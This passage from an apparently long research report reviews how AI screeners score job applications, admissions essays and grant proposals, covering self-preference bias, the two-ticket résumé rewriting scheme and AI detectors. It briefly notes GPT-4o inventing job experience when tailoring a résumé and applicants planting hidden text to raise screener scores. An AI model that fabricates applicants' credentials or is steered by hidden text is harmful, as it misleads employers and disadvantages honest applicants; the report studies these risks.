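The task alone could produce much of the contrast. Suppose a screener has a very slight preference for every AI summary over the human one. If it must choose, it picks the AI summary every time, which gives the maximum preference of 100 points. If it scores each summary instead, the two scores might differ by 0.1, or not at all after rounding. A forced choice shows how consistent a preference is but little about how strong it is. A consistent preference can be enough to decide between close rivals when an employer ranks applicants and takes the top few, but its strength matters more when the employer passes everyone above 6 out of 10.

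Scoring doesn't remove self-preference altogether. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even when AI judges marked answers against set criteria, and found it was stronger when a judge recognised its own text.

Both studies compared AI text with other AI text, and their results largely agree. The preferences are smaller than those for AI text over human text, vary between models and sometimes favour a rival model's text. The largest divide is therefore probably between applicants who use an AI tool and those who don't. Privacy International's small test of commercial platforms supports this, as ChatGPT-written CVs outscored human ones. But Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters, so the size of this divide in a system that scores full applications is still unknown.

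Newer models may also behave differently. GPT-4o and the other models in the first study are now old, and adding a CV was enough to change the second study's ranking. The broad pattern is more reliable than any one tool's ranking.

### Does cheap AI help level the field?

Some applicants have always had better help than others. A well-off graduate could pay a coach or ask a parent in the same profession to rewrite her letter, while someone writing in a second language had to manage alone. A chatbot now gives both fluent prose for little or nothing. According to this objection, if screeners score that prose highly, they may treat applicants more equally than recruiters did when good prose was expensive.

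There is good evidence that writing help can be useful without misleading employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment on 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in 2021. A random half got software that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles. Among those who completed a profile and got approval, the software raised the share who found work in the first month from about 3.1% to 3.3%, an increase of 8%.

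Employers who hired people with corrected profiles rated them 8.84 out of 10 on average, against 8.835 for the group without help. If good writing had mattered mainly as a sign of ability, these employers should have been disappointed and given lower ratings. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see ability that is already there.

The weakest spellers improved most, and spelling improved more among people from countries where English isn't the main language. This supports the levelling argument. But the gain in hiring did not differ significantly between the two language groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the software narrowed the hiring gap between them. It also couldn't measure how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to people without the software.

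That software corrected what people had written. A generative tool can also supply the content, including an apparent interest in the employer's project. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies one such tool, which Freelancer.com launched in April 2023. Members who paid at least $8.95 a month could click once to get a cover letter written for a particular job. Using the tool raised the match between letter and job post by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written less tailored letters gained more, so the tool narrowed the gap in letter quality.

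The tool also made good letters less useful to applicants. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. It fell even for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had helped write.

### What employers lose when every letter is good

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a second study of Freelancer.com, examined 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $150. In that period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. By 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth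 only about $15. Among letters from the site's AI tool, workers had spent less time on the more tailored ones.

The 19% drop in the hiring of able workers comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the letters, so employers could judge only by price and visible facts such as past ratings. The drop was among the most able fifth of workers, while employers hired the least able fifth 14% more often. One reason is that able workers tended to charge more, and without letters they had no good way to show they were worth the higher price.

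This is an estimate of how much the letters had been worth, but in the real market tailoring still had some value in 2024. In the months after the AI tool's launch, Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring, in wages or in the share of jobs completed. Their data can't show whether employers hired less able people, as the simulation predicts.

As employers paid less attention to letters, the correlation between a worker's reputation on the site and getting a reply rose by 22%. A reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. AI writing help may therefore remove the disadvantage of writing poorly while making it harder to start out without a reputation.

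People may adapt better than AI screeners. Experienced employers on Freelancer.com reduced their reliance on tailored letters more than inexperienced employers did. But the screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested in 2026 still rewarded applications that closely matched the job advert, which AI tools can now produce with one click. An employer who uses a general-purpose model without adjusting it may therefore be rewarding a close match that is no longer a good sign of effort.

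The levelling argument is right that cheap writing tools reduce the advantage of people with coaches. But when letters become more alike, differences that have nothing to do with ability can decide more of the close cases. An applicant who writes her own letter, perhaps because she thinks the employer wants that, gets no benefit from the levelling. It would be better if employers let applicants use the tools to correct their writing and then gave the letter little weight.

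### Price, knowledge or luck

The two laptop models that came last are free, but they are also much smaller than the others, so Pagan and colleagues can't separate the effect of size from that of price. Among the other nine, the more expensive models didn't reliably score better. The cheaper "Flash" and "mini" models took the top places, ahead of the flagships GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With letters alone, GPT-4o-mini also easily beat its successor, GPT-5-mini.

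Price can also limit how many applications people send. On Freelancer.com, free members could not use the AI tool and could send only six applications a month, while Plus members could send 100. The people who could use the tool submitted 85% of all applications, so the limit may have held back poorer workers more than the lack of a writing tool did. A premium model may also help more with whole résumés than with letters, which is one reason for the two-ticket scheme.

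Knowledge seems to matter more for whether people use AI and how well they use it. About a third of the Freelancer.com workers with access to the tool never tried it, though it cost them nothing extra. Those who tried it mostly sent its drafts with little or no change. Workers who had previously written better letters spent longer editing the drafts, and a given worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on the editing. That may be partly because workers edited longer for jobs that interested them more. If the editing itself helped, good writers keep part of their old advantage.

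Knowing which tool suits a particular screener is much harder. Even someone who knew the employer's model would have to guess whether it scores letters with or without the CV. But an exact match may not be necessary. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family. In the letter-only test, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked the older Gemini 3 Flash almost as far above the middle as it ranked itself. An applicant who uses the most popular family of models may therefore match many employers without trying.

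For most people who already use AI, then, having the right tool is largely luck. Bad luck matters less if it falls on different people each time. Pagan and colleagues measured how much screeners agreed on which tool wrote a candidate's best letter, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The average was 0.63 when screeners saw only the letters and 0.27 when they also saw the CV. With the CV, an applicant whose tool does badly at one employer has a fair chance of doing better at the next. With letters alone, the same tool tends to do badly everywhere, so an applicant who sends out fifty letters may get fifty low scores and have no way to discover why.

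## Giving every applicant the same AI help: the two-ticket scheme

In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) propose a two-ticket scheme for employers, who can't control which writing tools applicants use. The employer runs every résumé through a good tool, scores both the original and the revised version, and counts the higher score. The aim is to give an applicant who has never used a chatbot much the same help as one who pays for the best model.

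### What rewriting did to scores

The idea came from an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues asked eight models to improve 100 technology-sector résumés without adding facts. Half the résumés came from people in the occupation the job called for, and half from people in a different one. Resume Matcher, an open-source program, then scored each version by how closely its words matched the job description.

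Some tools raised scores much more than others. In a larger set of 520 résumés, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the scores of 75%, while the open model Mixtral-8x7B did so for only half. For a product manager's job at DoorDash, the strongest tools made unqualified applicants look as good as qualified applicants who had used no tool. For a designer's job at Google, which required more distinctive skills, these tools mostly widened qualified applicants' lead.

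Cohen and colleagues' price list only partly supports their description of the stronger tools as the more expensive ones. DeepSeek-V3 was among the most effective and cost less than half as much as GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini was the cheapest of the eight tools, and it later did almost as well as GPT-4o in the test of the scheme.

A second rewrite by the same model added little, because the first had already put the language and layout into a conventional form. The scheme relies on this effect. An applicant who has already used a good tool should gain little from the employer's rewrite, while one who hasn't should gain a lot.

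### The model and the procedure

The model divides a résumé into fundamental features, such as skills, education and years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary and organisation. A writing tool keeps the fundamentals and replaces the style with a random draw that depends only on the tool. The privileged and unprivileged groups of applicants have the same mix of résumés and qualifications and differ only in their tools. The privileged group's tool is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of quality. Using a tool takes no money or effort, unlike gaming in the earlier two-group model.

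The procedure has four steps:

1. The employer chooses a cutoff and a rewriting tool, and tells applicants neither.
2. Each applicant has her group's tool rewrite her résumé, and submits whichever version would score higher.
3. The employer's tool rewrites what she submitted.
4. The screener scores both versions, and the employer accepts her if either reaches the cutoff.

The employer doesn't need to know which group an applicant belongs to or whether she used AI. Counting the higher score also protects people whose résumés the tool makes worse, which is a real risk given that GPT-4o failed to improve one in four. Cost is no obstacle, since rewriting 10,000 résumés of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) each would cost about $60 at the GPT-4o prices Cohen and colleagues list.

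### Why a second ticket narrows the gap

Suppose a résumé scores below the cutoff as first written. The privileged group's tool raises it above the cutoff with probability 0.6, and the other group's tool does so with probability 0.2. The same applicant's chance of acceptance then differs by 0.4 depending on which tool she uses.

Now suppose the employer's rewrite passes with probability 0.5, whatever happened to the first version. The applicant fails only if both versions fail, so her chance of acceptance is:

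- privileged group: 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8
- other group: 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

The gap has halved to 0.2. In general, if the two groups' tools succeed with probabilities p and u and the employer's tool succeeds with probability h, the gap is

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)] − [1 − (1 − u)(1 − h)] = (1 − h)(p − u)

The second ticket matters only when the first fails, which happens more often for the group with the worse tool. The main theorem applies this reasoning to every résumé and shows that, as long as the cutoff stays the same, the second ticket never widens the gap between the groups or lowers either group's true positive rate.

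The employer could also rewrite each résumé several times and accept the applicant if any version passes. Each additional independent rewrite multiplies the gap by 1 − h, which is 1/2 in this example.

| Employer's rewrites | Privileged group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Cohen and colleagues prove that with enough rewrites, the outcome no longer depends on the applicant's group. Anyone whose résumé has some chance of passing after a rewrite is eventually accepted, and everyone else gets the decision their original résumé would have received.

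The halving depends on the rewrites being independent, which fits poorly with the finding that a second rewrite changes little. If the employer's tool leaves an already polished résumé as it was, the privileged applicant's chance stays at 0.6 while the other applicant's rises to 0.6, so a single rewrite closes the gap. But further rewrites would then hardly change anyone's chances, so any gap that remained after the first would persist. One extra ticket may therefore narrow the gap more than the formula predicts, while many extra tickets may narrow it less.

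### The test on 520 résumés

To test the scheme, Cohen and colleagues scored 260 résumés from project managers and 260 from designers for the DoorDash and Google jobs. They counted an applicant as qualified if his occupation matched the job. The employer and a random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o. The other half had either no tool, the older GPT-3.5, or GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the results with the usual single ticket and with two.

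| Job | Unprivileged group's tool | True positive rate | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | none | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| Manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| Manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| Designer | none | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% → 36% | 0 → −1 |

The scheme helped designers who had no tool the most. Since the groups were equal in size, the figures imply that the share of that group's qualified members who were accepted rose from about one in twelve to more than one in three, while the privileged group's share rose only slightly. When the unprivileged group had GPT-4o-mini, there was almost no gap to close and the scheme changed almost nothing. The scheme eliminated the advantage of unequal access in only one of the four cases that began with a sizeable gap, although Cohen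 and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that giving everyone the same boost eliminates it.

The smaller changes may be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues repeated the test 500 times with different résumés for setting the cutoff, but they kept the same people in the same groups, so their error margins don't account for chance in who got which tool.

The test is also weak evidence of whether the scheme finds good employees. The DoorDash advert asked for at least five years in product management, yet every project manager counted as qualified. For that job, the screener classified 54.8% of applicants correctly with one ticket and 56.3% with two, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The true positive rates are low because the employer in the test set a very high cutoff to try to avoid accepting any unqualified applicants. Many employers would rather interview a few unqualified people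 than reject nine out of ten qualified ones.

### What happens if the cutoff moves

The two-ticket theorem assumes that the employer keeps the same cutoff. According to Cohen and colleagues, this is guaranteed if the employer's tool is no better than the privileged group's. An employer who wants no unqualified hires must set the cutoff at the highest score an unqualified applicant can reach. If the best applicant tool already determines that score, an employer tool that is no better can't raise it.

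The theorem about many tickets assumes the reverse, that the employer's tool is at least as good as the privileged group's. Both conditions hold only if the two tools are equally good, as they were in the test. The first condition is enough to keep the cutoff unchanged, but the cutoff might stay the same without it. The proof uses the second condition only to rule out résumés that an applicant's tool could raise above the cutoff but the employer's never could.

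The serious problem with many tickets is that they also help unqualified applicants. If a stronger employer tool gives an unqualified résumé a 10% chance of passing, ten independent rewrites raise that chance to 65%. The groups become equal only because nearly everyone passes. To prevent this, the employer must raise the cutoff, but then the proof no longer guarantees that qualified people are better off. Cohen and colleagues advise employers to use the strongest tool that is still weaker than the applicants' best. This advice is hard to follow when employers can't see what applicants use and new models keep appearing.

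The cutoff did rise in their data, from 84.3 with one ticket to 86.1 with two, in a check that used GPT-4o-mini as the employer's tool. When the researchers also reshuffled the groups each time, it rose only from 85.3 to 85.8. They call the difference slight and suggest that it arose because some high-scoring unqualified designers had been in the group without a tool. But 1.8 points is most of what GPT-4o added to their example of a manager's résumé, which went from 79.4 to 81.9. An applicant whose polished résumé scored 85 would have passed under the one-ticket cutoff and could fail under the two-ticket cutoff. The subsidy in the two-group model also did harm by raising the cutoff.

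A fixed number of places also forces the employer to become stricter. Suppose 100 people in each group have the résumé from the worked example and there are 80 places for them. With one ticket, 60 privileged applicants and 20 others pass, filling all the places. With two tickets, 80 and 60 pass. If the employer draws lots among these 140, about 46 privileged applicants and 34 others get in. This split is much fairer than 60 to 20, but the privileged group loses 14 places. The theorem's result that both groups gain holds only for an employer who can take more people.

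### Invented facts, hidden text and other screeners

Cohen and colleagues' model assumes that a writing tool never changes the facts. In early trials, GPT-4o readily changed them. When asked to tailor a game designer's résumé to a management job, it described him as a project manager who had run whole projects. The researchers therefore told the language models not to add facts, and found no invented facts in the sample of results they checked by hand.

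The paper's printed example is less reassuring. The original résumé lists skills in preparing project documents and, separately, a current job as a project manager, with no description of the job. GPT-4o's version presents those skills as duties the person performs in that job. This may be true, but the original doesn't say so, and a recruiter would take it as evidence of experience. An applicant who uses her own tool can read the result before sending it, but under the two-ticket scheme she may never see the version that got her the interview. An employer who adopts the scheme should use the rewrite only for scoring and show recruiters what the applicant submitted.

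The scheme can't remove an advantage gained from hidden text either, because the submitted file keeps the score the hidden text earned it, and the higher of the two scores counts. The employer's model may also read a hidden list of skills and work them into the rewrite as ordinary experience, which could raise that version's score too. The employer should delete hidden text before scoring either version.

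Resume Matcher compares words, but many newer screeners use an LLM, which responds to much more than wording. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed the length, structure, polish or layout of artificial résumés while keeping the evidence of skill the same. Small open LLMs reversed between 29% and 46% of their judgements about which of two candidates was better, while two word-matching programs reversed only 4% and 5%. The comparison favours the word-matching programs because the changes deliberately kept many key phrases, and these programs picked the stronger candidate only about half the time. Still, the results suggest that an extra rewrite could change an LLM's scores far more than it changed Resume Matcher's, for both qualified and unqualified applicants.

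Self-preference might help the scheme. If a screening model scores its own prose highest, an employer who also uses that model to rewrite résumés gives every applicant a version in the high-scoring style. People who write their own résumés would probably gain most. Nobody has tested this, and the models in the original test are now old, so the size of the gaps in today's applicant pools is unknown.

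### Free tools, forms and interviews

An employer or job site could instead offer every applicant a free writing tool. The best evidence for this approach comes from van Inwegen and colleagues' experiment with spelling and style corrections. More of the people who got help were hired, and they didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, which makes it more likely that the better writing itself was the reason. Evidence for generative tools is weaker. Cui and colleagues found that access to Freelancer.com's letter-writing tool raised the chance of a reply by 5.2%, but this result was not robust. A free tool also helps only the people who use it, whereas the two-ticket scheme helps even applicants who don't know help exists.

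Both approaches make polish useless as evidence, which is an improvement if polish only showed who had the better tool but a loss if it showed care or ability. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without letters, workers overall were 4% worse off, while employers were very slightly better off because wages fell. Employers may therefore have little financial reason to repair the damage. But the simulation removed the applications' information altogether, whereas a good rewrite would keep the facts.

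Structured forms go further by removing the prose. An applicant who enters dates, licences and job titles in fixed fields has little style to polish. Direct evidence on these forms is scarce. In Chen and Xiao's study, a program that read only listed skills, tasks and years of experience ranked every pair correctly, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers had used the same facts to decide who was better. Forms also do nothing about false entries, and they leave out any strength that has no field.

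Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, give a theoretical argument for relying on applicants' records, meaning their credentials and work history. In their model, employers can see the record but must infer other qualities from materials such as cover letters and take-home tasks, which some applicants can inflate much more easily than others. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the best screening rule gets closer to choosing by the record alone. They consider every possible rule, including randomised ones, and count applicants' wasted effort as a loss. They assume that among people with equal records, skill at inflating materials is unrelated to skill at the job.

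Choosing by the record is hard on newcomers, so Qian and Yu add an optional second route for some applicants whose records fall short. These applicants must clear a hurdle high enough that weak candidates won't find the effort worthwhile. The second route captures most of the value the application materials still have, but the people who clear the hurdle are both able and among the best at inflating their materials. An able newcomer with no talent for self-presentation is still excluded. The two-ticket scheme tries to shrink the differences in self-presentation skill that Qian and Yu take as given, so it may suit employers who want to keep the application open to people without a record.

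Work samples and interviews produce new evidence instead. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), an AI system interviewed applicants and sent reports to recruiters. Candidates shortlisted with these reports passed a later human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other. The human interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points. Two of the authors are affiliated with the recruiting company micro1. The reports improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information.

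But 75% of the people invited to the AI interview didn't complete it. If they dropped out because they lacked time, a quiet room or confidence with the technology, the interview replaced one access gap with another. An applicant can also have the same AI that wrote her letter complete an unsupervised work sample.

An employer could also draw lots among applicants whose scores are too close to separate, but when a rewrite costs almost nothing, this spreads the advantage of a better writing tool over more people without reducing the total. Suppose the cutoff is 73 and the tool adds 2 points, so that everyone with an original score between 71 and 73 gains a place by using it. If the employer instead gives everyone between 70 and 76 a 50% chance, the tool raises the chances of people up to 2 points below 70 from zero to 50%, and of people up to 2 points below 76 from 50% to 100%. Each person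 gains half as much, but twice as many people gain if scores are evenly spread.

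## Application essays and grant proposals read by AI

Universities and research funders also judge free text, but those that have described their AI systems say that a person still reads each application or checks each rejection. So an applicant who games the AI usually has to convince a human reader as well. There is good evidence that applicants use AI to write their essays and proposals and that some institutions use it to read them, but no study has yet shown that gaming an AI reader won anyone a university place or a grant.

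### How universities use AI to read essays

In July 2025, Virginia Tech (2025) announced that an LLM would replace one of the two people who score each application essay. The university had just received a record 57,622 first-year applications, and Gecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press that there were 7,000 places. Each applicant writes four short essays, and the university expected the model to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

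At Virginia Tech, a person and an AI model each score an essay on a 12-point scale. If their scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads it. Under the old system, two human readers could differ by up to four points before a third read the essay. The university's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model as confirming the human score, and admissions staff make all final decisions.

The two-point limit restricts what an applicant could gain by writing for the model. The university's announcement doesn't explain how it combines the human and model scores. If the human score stands, the applicant gains nothing. If the university averages the two, raising the model's score from 8 to 10 on an essay that a person scored at 8 would raise the average from 8 to 9. Raising the model's score to 11 would bring in a second human reader. One point on one essay might still matter to an applicant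 near the cutoff, but an applicant whose résumé rises several places in an AI ranking gains much more.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) uses an older kind of software, Project Essay Grade, made by Measurement Incorporated, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025). The software predicts the score a person would give an essay by comparing its features with those of essays that people have marked. It scores grammar and writing style, on a scale of one to four according to EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays*. UNC told the student newspaper that a person reads every essay and that the automated score is an additional data point.

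A chatbot can easily write grammatical, fluent sentences, so an AI-polished essay may well score higher with this software. No one has published a test of this, and there is no evidence that a higher score has changed a decision at UNC.

Few other universities say they use AI to score essays. GradPilot's *Which Colleges Use AI to Read Essays (2026)?*, a guide from a commercial admissions site, lists only UNC and Virginia Tech as confirmed cases. It also says that about half of admissions offices use AI, mostly on transcripts and recommendation letters. That figure is uncertain, since an official at the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that the practice is too new to measure easily.

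Some universities use AI to summarise applications instead. Stony Brook University has tested tools that summarise essays and recommendation letters and point out circumstances such as an illness or a parent's death. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript, and a person then reads the essay, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. A summary can influence a decision even without a score, because it affects which facts an admissions officer notices first. An applicant who mentions a hardship only indirectly may lose out if the model misses it.

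The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to check whether applicants understand their own work. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty members review the recording. The interview is harder to game with a writing tool because applicants have to answer questions about the project.

### Which applicants use AI, and how they fare

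*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI use in admissions essays, covering 81,663 applications to a selective American engineering school. It compares applicants whose application fee was waived because of financial need with those who paid it. The applications came from five admission cycles, and only the last, 2023–24, fell fully after the release of ChatGPT.

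The researchers could not see who had used AI, so they estimated AI use from the text. They had GPT-4o write essays on the same questions and compared its word patterns with those of essays from before ChatGPT. They scored each new essay from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the AI text. The scores are better for comparing groups than for judging individuals, since the average was already 0.03 to 0.05 before the sharp rise in 2024.

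| | Fee waiver | No fee waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI score, 2023–24 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| No detectable AI use, 2023–24 | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Heavy use (score above 0.13), 2023–24 | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, earlier cycles | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, 2023–24 | 12.3% | 26.3% |

Similar shares of poorer and better-off applicants seem to have used AI, but poorer applicants were more likely to use it heavily, contrary to the usual worry that they can't get the tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that these applicants use chatbots in place of tutors and coaches they can't afford.

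Applicants with higher AI scores did worse. After the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and background, an AI score of 0.13 went with 22% lower odds of success for applicants with a fee waiver and 11% lower odds for the others. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Lee and colleagues describe the penalty as more than twice as large for poorer applicants.

In percentage points, however, the penalties are nearly equal. At each group's average success rate, the lower odds would reduce the chance of success from 12.3% to 9.8% for an applicant with a fee waiver and from 26.3% to 24.0% for one without. The poorer applicant loses a larger share of her chances, a fifth rather than about a twelfth, mainly because her chances were lower to begin with.

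AI use also explains little of the growing gap between the groups, which widened by 3.3 points after ChatGPT's release. Even if AI use caused the whole penalty, the groups' average AI scores would account for less than one of those points. Around the same time, in June 2023, the Supreme Court restricted race-conscious admissions. The groups' results had already begun to diverge in 2022, probably because test requirements changed during the pandemic.

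It is also unclear whether AI use caused any of the penalty. An essay full of stock phrases may resemble AI text whoever wrote it, and readers may mark it down because it is dull. Lee and colleagues suggest that readers may be more suspicious of polished prose from a poorer applicant, or that richer students may edit AI text more skilfully. Poorer students who used AI did write slightly shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary, but adjusting for eleven measures of style reduced the difference in penalties by only 7.1%. The researchers don't report that the school scored essays with AI, so the results probably reflect how people read the essays.

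A smaller study found neither a benefit nor a penalty from apparent AI use. Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on 6,000 essays submitted to an American medical school. GPTZero rated 12.3% of personal statements from 2023–24 as more likely than not to involve AI, up from 2.7% in 2021–22. The ratings did not differ significantly by applicants' socioeconomic status or predict who was interviewed or accepted. But the school accepted only 93 of the 1,189 applicants sampled from 2023–24, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

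Neither study found that using AI helped applicants get in. It could still help at a university that scores essays automatically, because software may give higher scores for polish that human readers ignore or distrust.

### Chatbots and paid coaches

Access to essay coaching was unequal long before chatbots. Lee and colleagues review research that found students from richer families use a more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences in their essays, partly because their families can buy professional help.

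A good admissions coach knows what selective universities look for and can question a student until he remembers an incident worth writing about. A chatbot can ask questions too, but a student who doesn't know what makes a good essay may just ask it to write one. The result may sound privileged but contain little about him. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* reports that Cornell University researchers found AI-written essays most resembled those of male students from privileged backgrounds, with longer words and less variety than human essays in general.

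The risk of being caught also differs. Detectors look for patterns typical of AI text, which a human coach doesn't leave. Readers may suspect an essay that seems too polished for the rest of the application, but they can't easily prove a coach was involved. A university that polices AI and ignores coaching therefore mainly penalizes the cheaper form of help. Some selective universities are trying to address both, and Gecker reports that they have adopted AI tools to vet applications shaped by expensive consultants. A coach could still rehearse a student for an interview like Caltech's, but the student would at least have to learn the material.

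### What applicants must declare

Most of the rules require applicants to promise that they have not misused AI, but few require them to describe how they used it. The shared application service for American medical schools made every applicant in 2023–24 certify that their essays were not the work of another author or the product of AI. The University of Virginia requires a pledge that application materials are "your original work, not primarily a product of AI", according to GradPilot's *T21-T32 Universities on AI*. The university allows applicants to use AI for brainstorming and grammar but not to generate any of the writing. Correcting grammar is hard to distinguish from generating text, because a tool that corrects a clumsy sentence often writes a new one.

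Enforcement also varies. GradPilot reports that Brigham Young University runs detection software and that the University of California can disqualify AI-generated content, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison does not use AI detectors. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants and those who are first in their families to attend college, argues in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that admissions offices should be open about how they detect AI.

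The medical school study shows why detection alone is weak evidence. Every applicant in 2023–24 had signed the certification, yet the detector flagged more than four times the share of personal statements it had flagged two years earlier. Some applicants probably broke the rule. But the detector also flagged 2.7% of statements in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, so nearly all of those flags were mistakes. If its error rate stayed the same, about one in five flags in 2023–24 was also a mistake, and running it on all 5,055 applicants that year would have cast suspicion on more than 100 innocent people.

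The detector's mistakes may affect some groups of applicants more than others. It rated essays by applicants who needed a visa about nine percentage points less likely to be fully human. Hagemann uses needing a visa as a rough proxy for having a first language other than English. These applicants may have used AI more, or the detector may have misclassified their writing. Hagemann advises schools not to use detectors on individual applicants.

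A rule that a university can't enforce puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, because they give up help that others continue to use. The evidence so far suggests that this disadvantage is small where people read the essays, but it could be larger where software scores the grammar and style.

### A funder that filters proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain uses AI to look for weak proposals before expert review. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the pilot. According to the paper's conference abstract, the algorithm looks for immature projects and suggests that a human overseer remove them. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in 2025 it flagged 122 of 714 applications for biomedical grants of up to €1 million. Science|Business reports that two human reviewers check whether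 the rejections are fair, and that the foundation's evaluators are sceptical of the system.

An applicant who games this filter gains only an ordinary review by experts, who can still reject a weak proposal. If the filter judges each proposal against a fixed standard, she also doesn't displace anyone else at this stage. The greater risk is to a good proposal that the filter wrongly flags. The two reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, but they know that the algorithm has predicted failure, which may make them more likely to agree.

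The foundation trained its model on successful applications from earlier years, so the model may favour proposals that resemble past winners, including in ways that have little to do with quality. Applicants who have seen successful proposals, perhaps because colleagues won grants, could exploit this more easily than newcomers could. There is no evidence yet that anyone has done so.

Other funders are considering how to use AI. Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues thank partners including the Austrian Science Fund, the German Research Foundation and the Research Council of Norway in *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders. Supporting the handbook doesn't mean that these funders filter proposals with AI.

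The two main American funders of academic science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), forbid reviewers from putting proposals into outside AI tools. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* explains that the agencies do this because they would lose control over where confidential, unpublished ideas are stored, not because they believe AI can't judge science.

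Reviewers who break this rule could affect the outcome as well as leak ideas. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites research in which AI-assisted reviews of scientific papers gave higher scores and led to more acceptances. An applicant can't control whether a reviewer uses AI, so this advantage would be luck unless she also knew how to write for the model.

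### AI-written proposals at NIH and NSF

The best evidence on whether AI writing helps win grants comes from confidential proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF proposals that two large American universities submitted between 2021 and 2025, including rejected proposals, which funders normally keep secret.

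The researchers estimated how much of each abstract an LLM had written or changed by comparing its words with those in abstracts from 2021 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those same abstracts. From 2023 on, the abstracts fell into two clusters, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with an estimated AI share of roughly 10–15%.

They then asked whether the same scientist was more likely to win funding with a proposal that showed more AI involvement, after adjusting for year, field and the amount requested. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. They found no significant link at NSF, where the smaller number of proposals made one harder to detect.

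Comparing scientists with themselves rules out the explanation that better scientists use more AI. But a scientist may use AI more on some kinds of project, such as safe ones that NIH would have funded anyway, so Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the higher success rate.

NIH's ban on outside AI tools also means that these proposals should have had human reviewers. If AI writing did help, it probably made the proposals clearer or more conventional to people. The result is not evidence that applicants gamed an AI screener. The study also can't establish whether there is an access gap, because it doesn't show which scientists lack good tools or the skill to use them.

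Proposals with more AI involvement were also closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, those with high involvement ranked about five percentiles lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement at NSF, and about four lower at NIH. To check whether wording alone explained this, the researchers measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts before and after an LLM rewrote them. It hardly changed, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more conventional.

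A scientist who changes her project to suit a funder isn't manipulating the screener in this report's sense, because she is offering different work. The public may still lose if fewer people propose unusual ideas. At NIH, projects with high AI involvement produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but the number of highly cited ones was not significantly higher.

A filter trained on past winners, like the one at "la Caixa", might strengthen this tendency, because AI drafting would make proposals more like earlier successes and the filter would favour them for it. Nobody has tested AI drafting and such a filter together. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers many more grants, using 221,425 abstracts from NIH, NSF and UK Research and Innovation. But they all describe funded projects, so they can't show whether AI improved anyone's chances.

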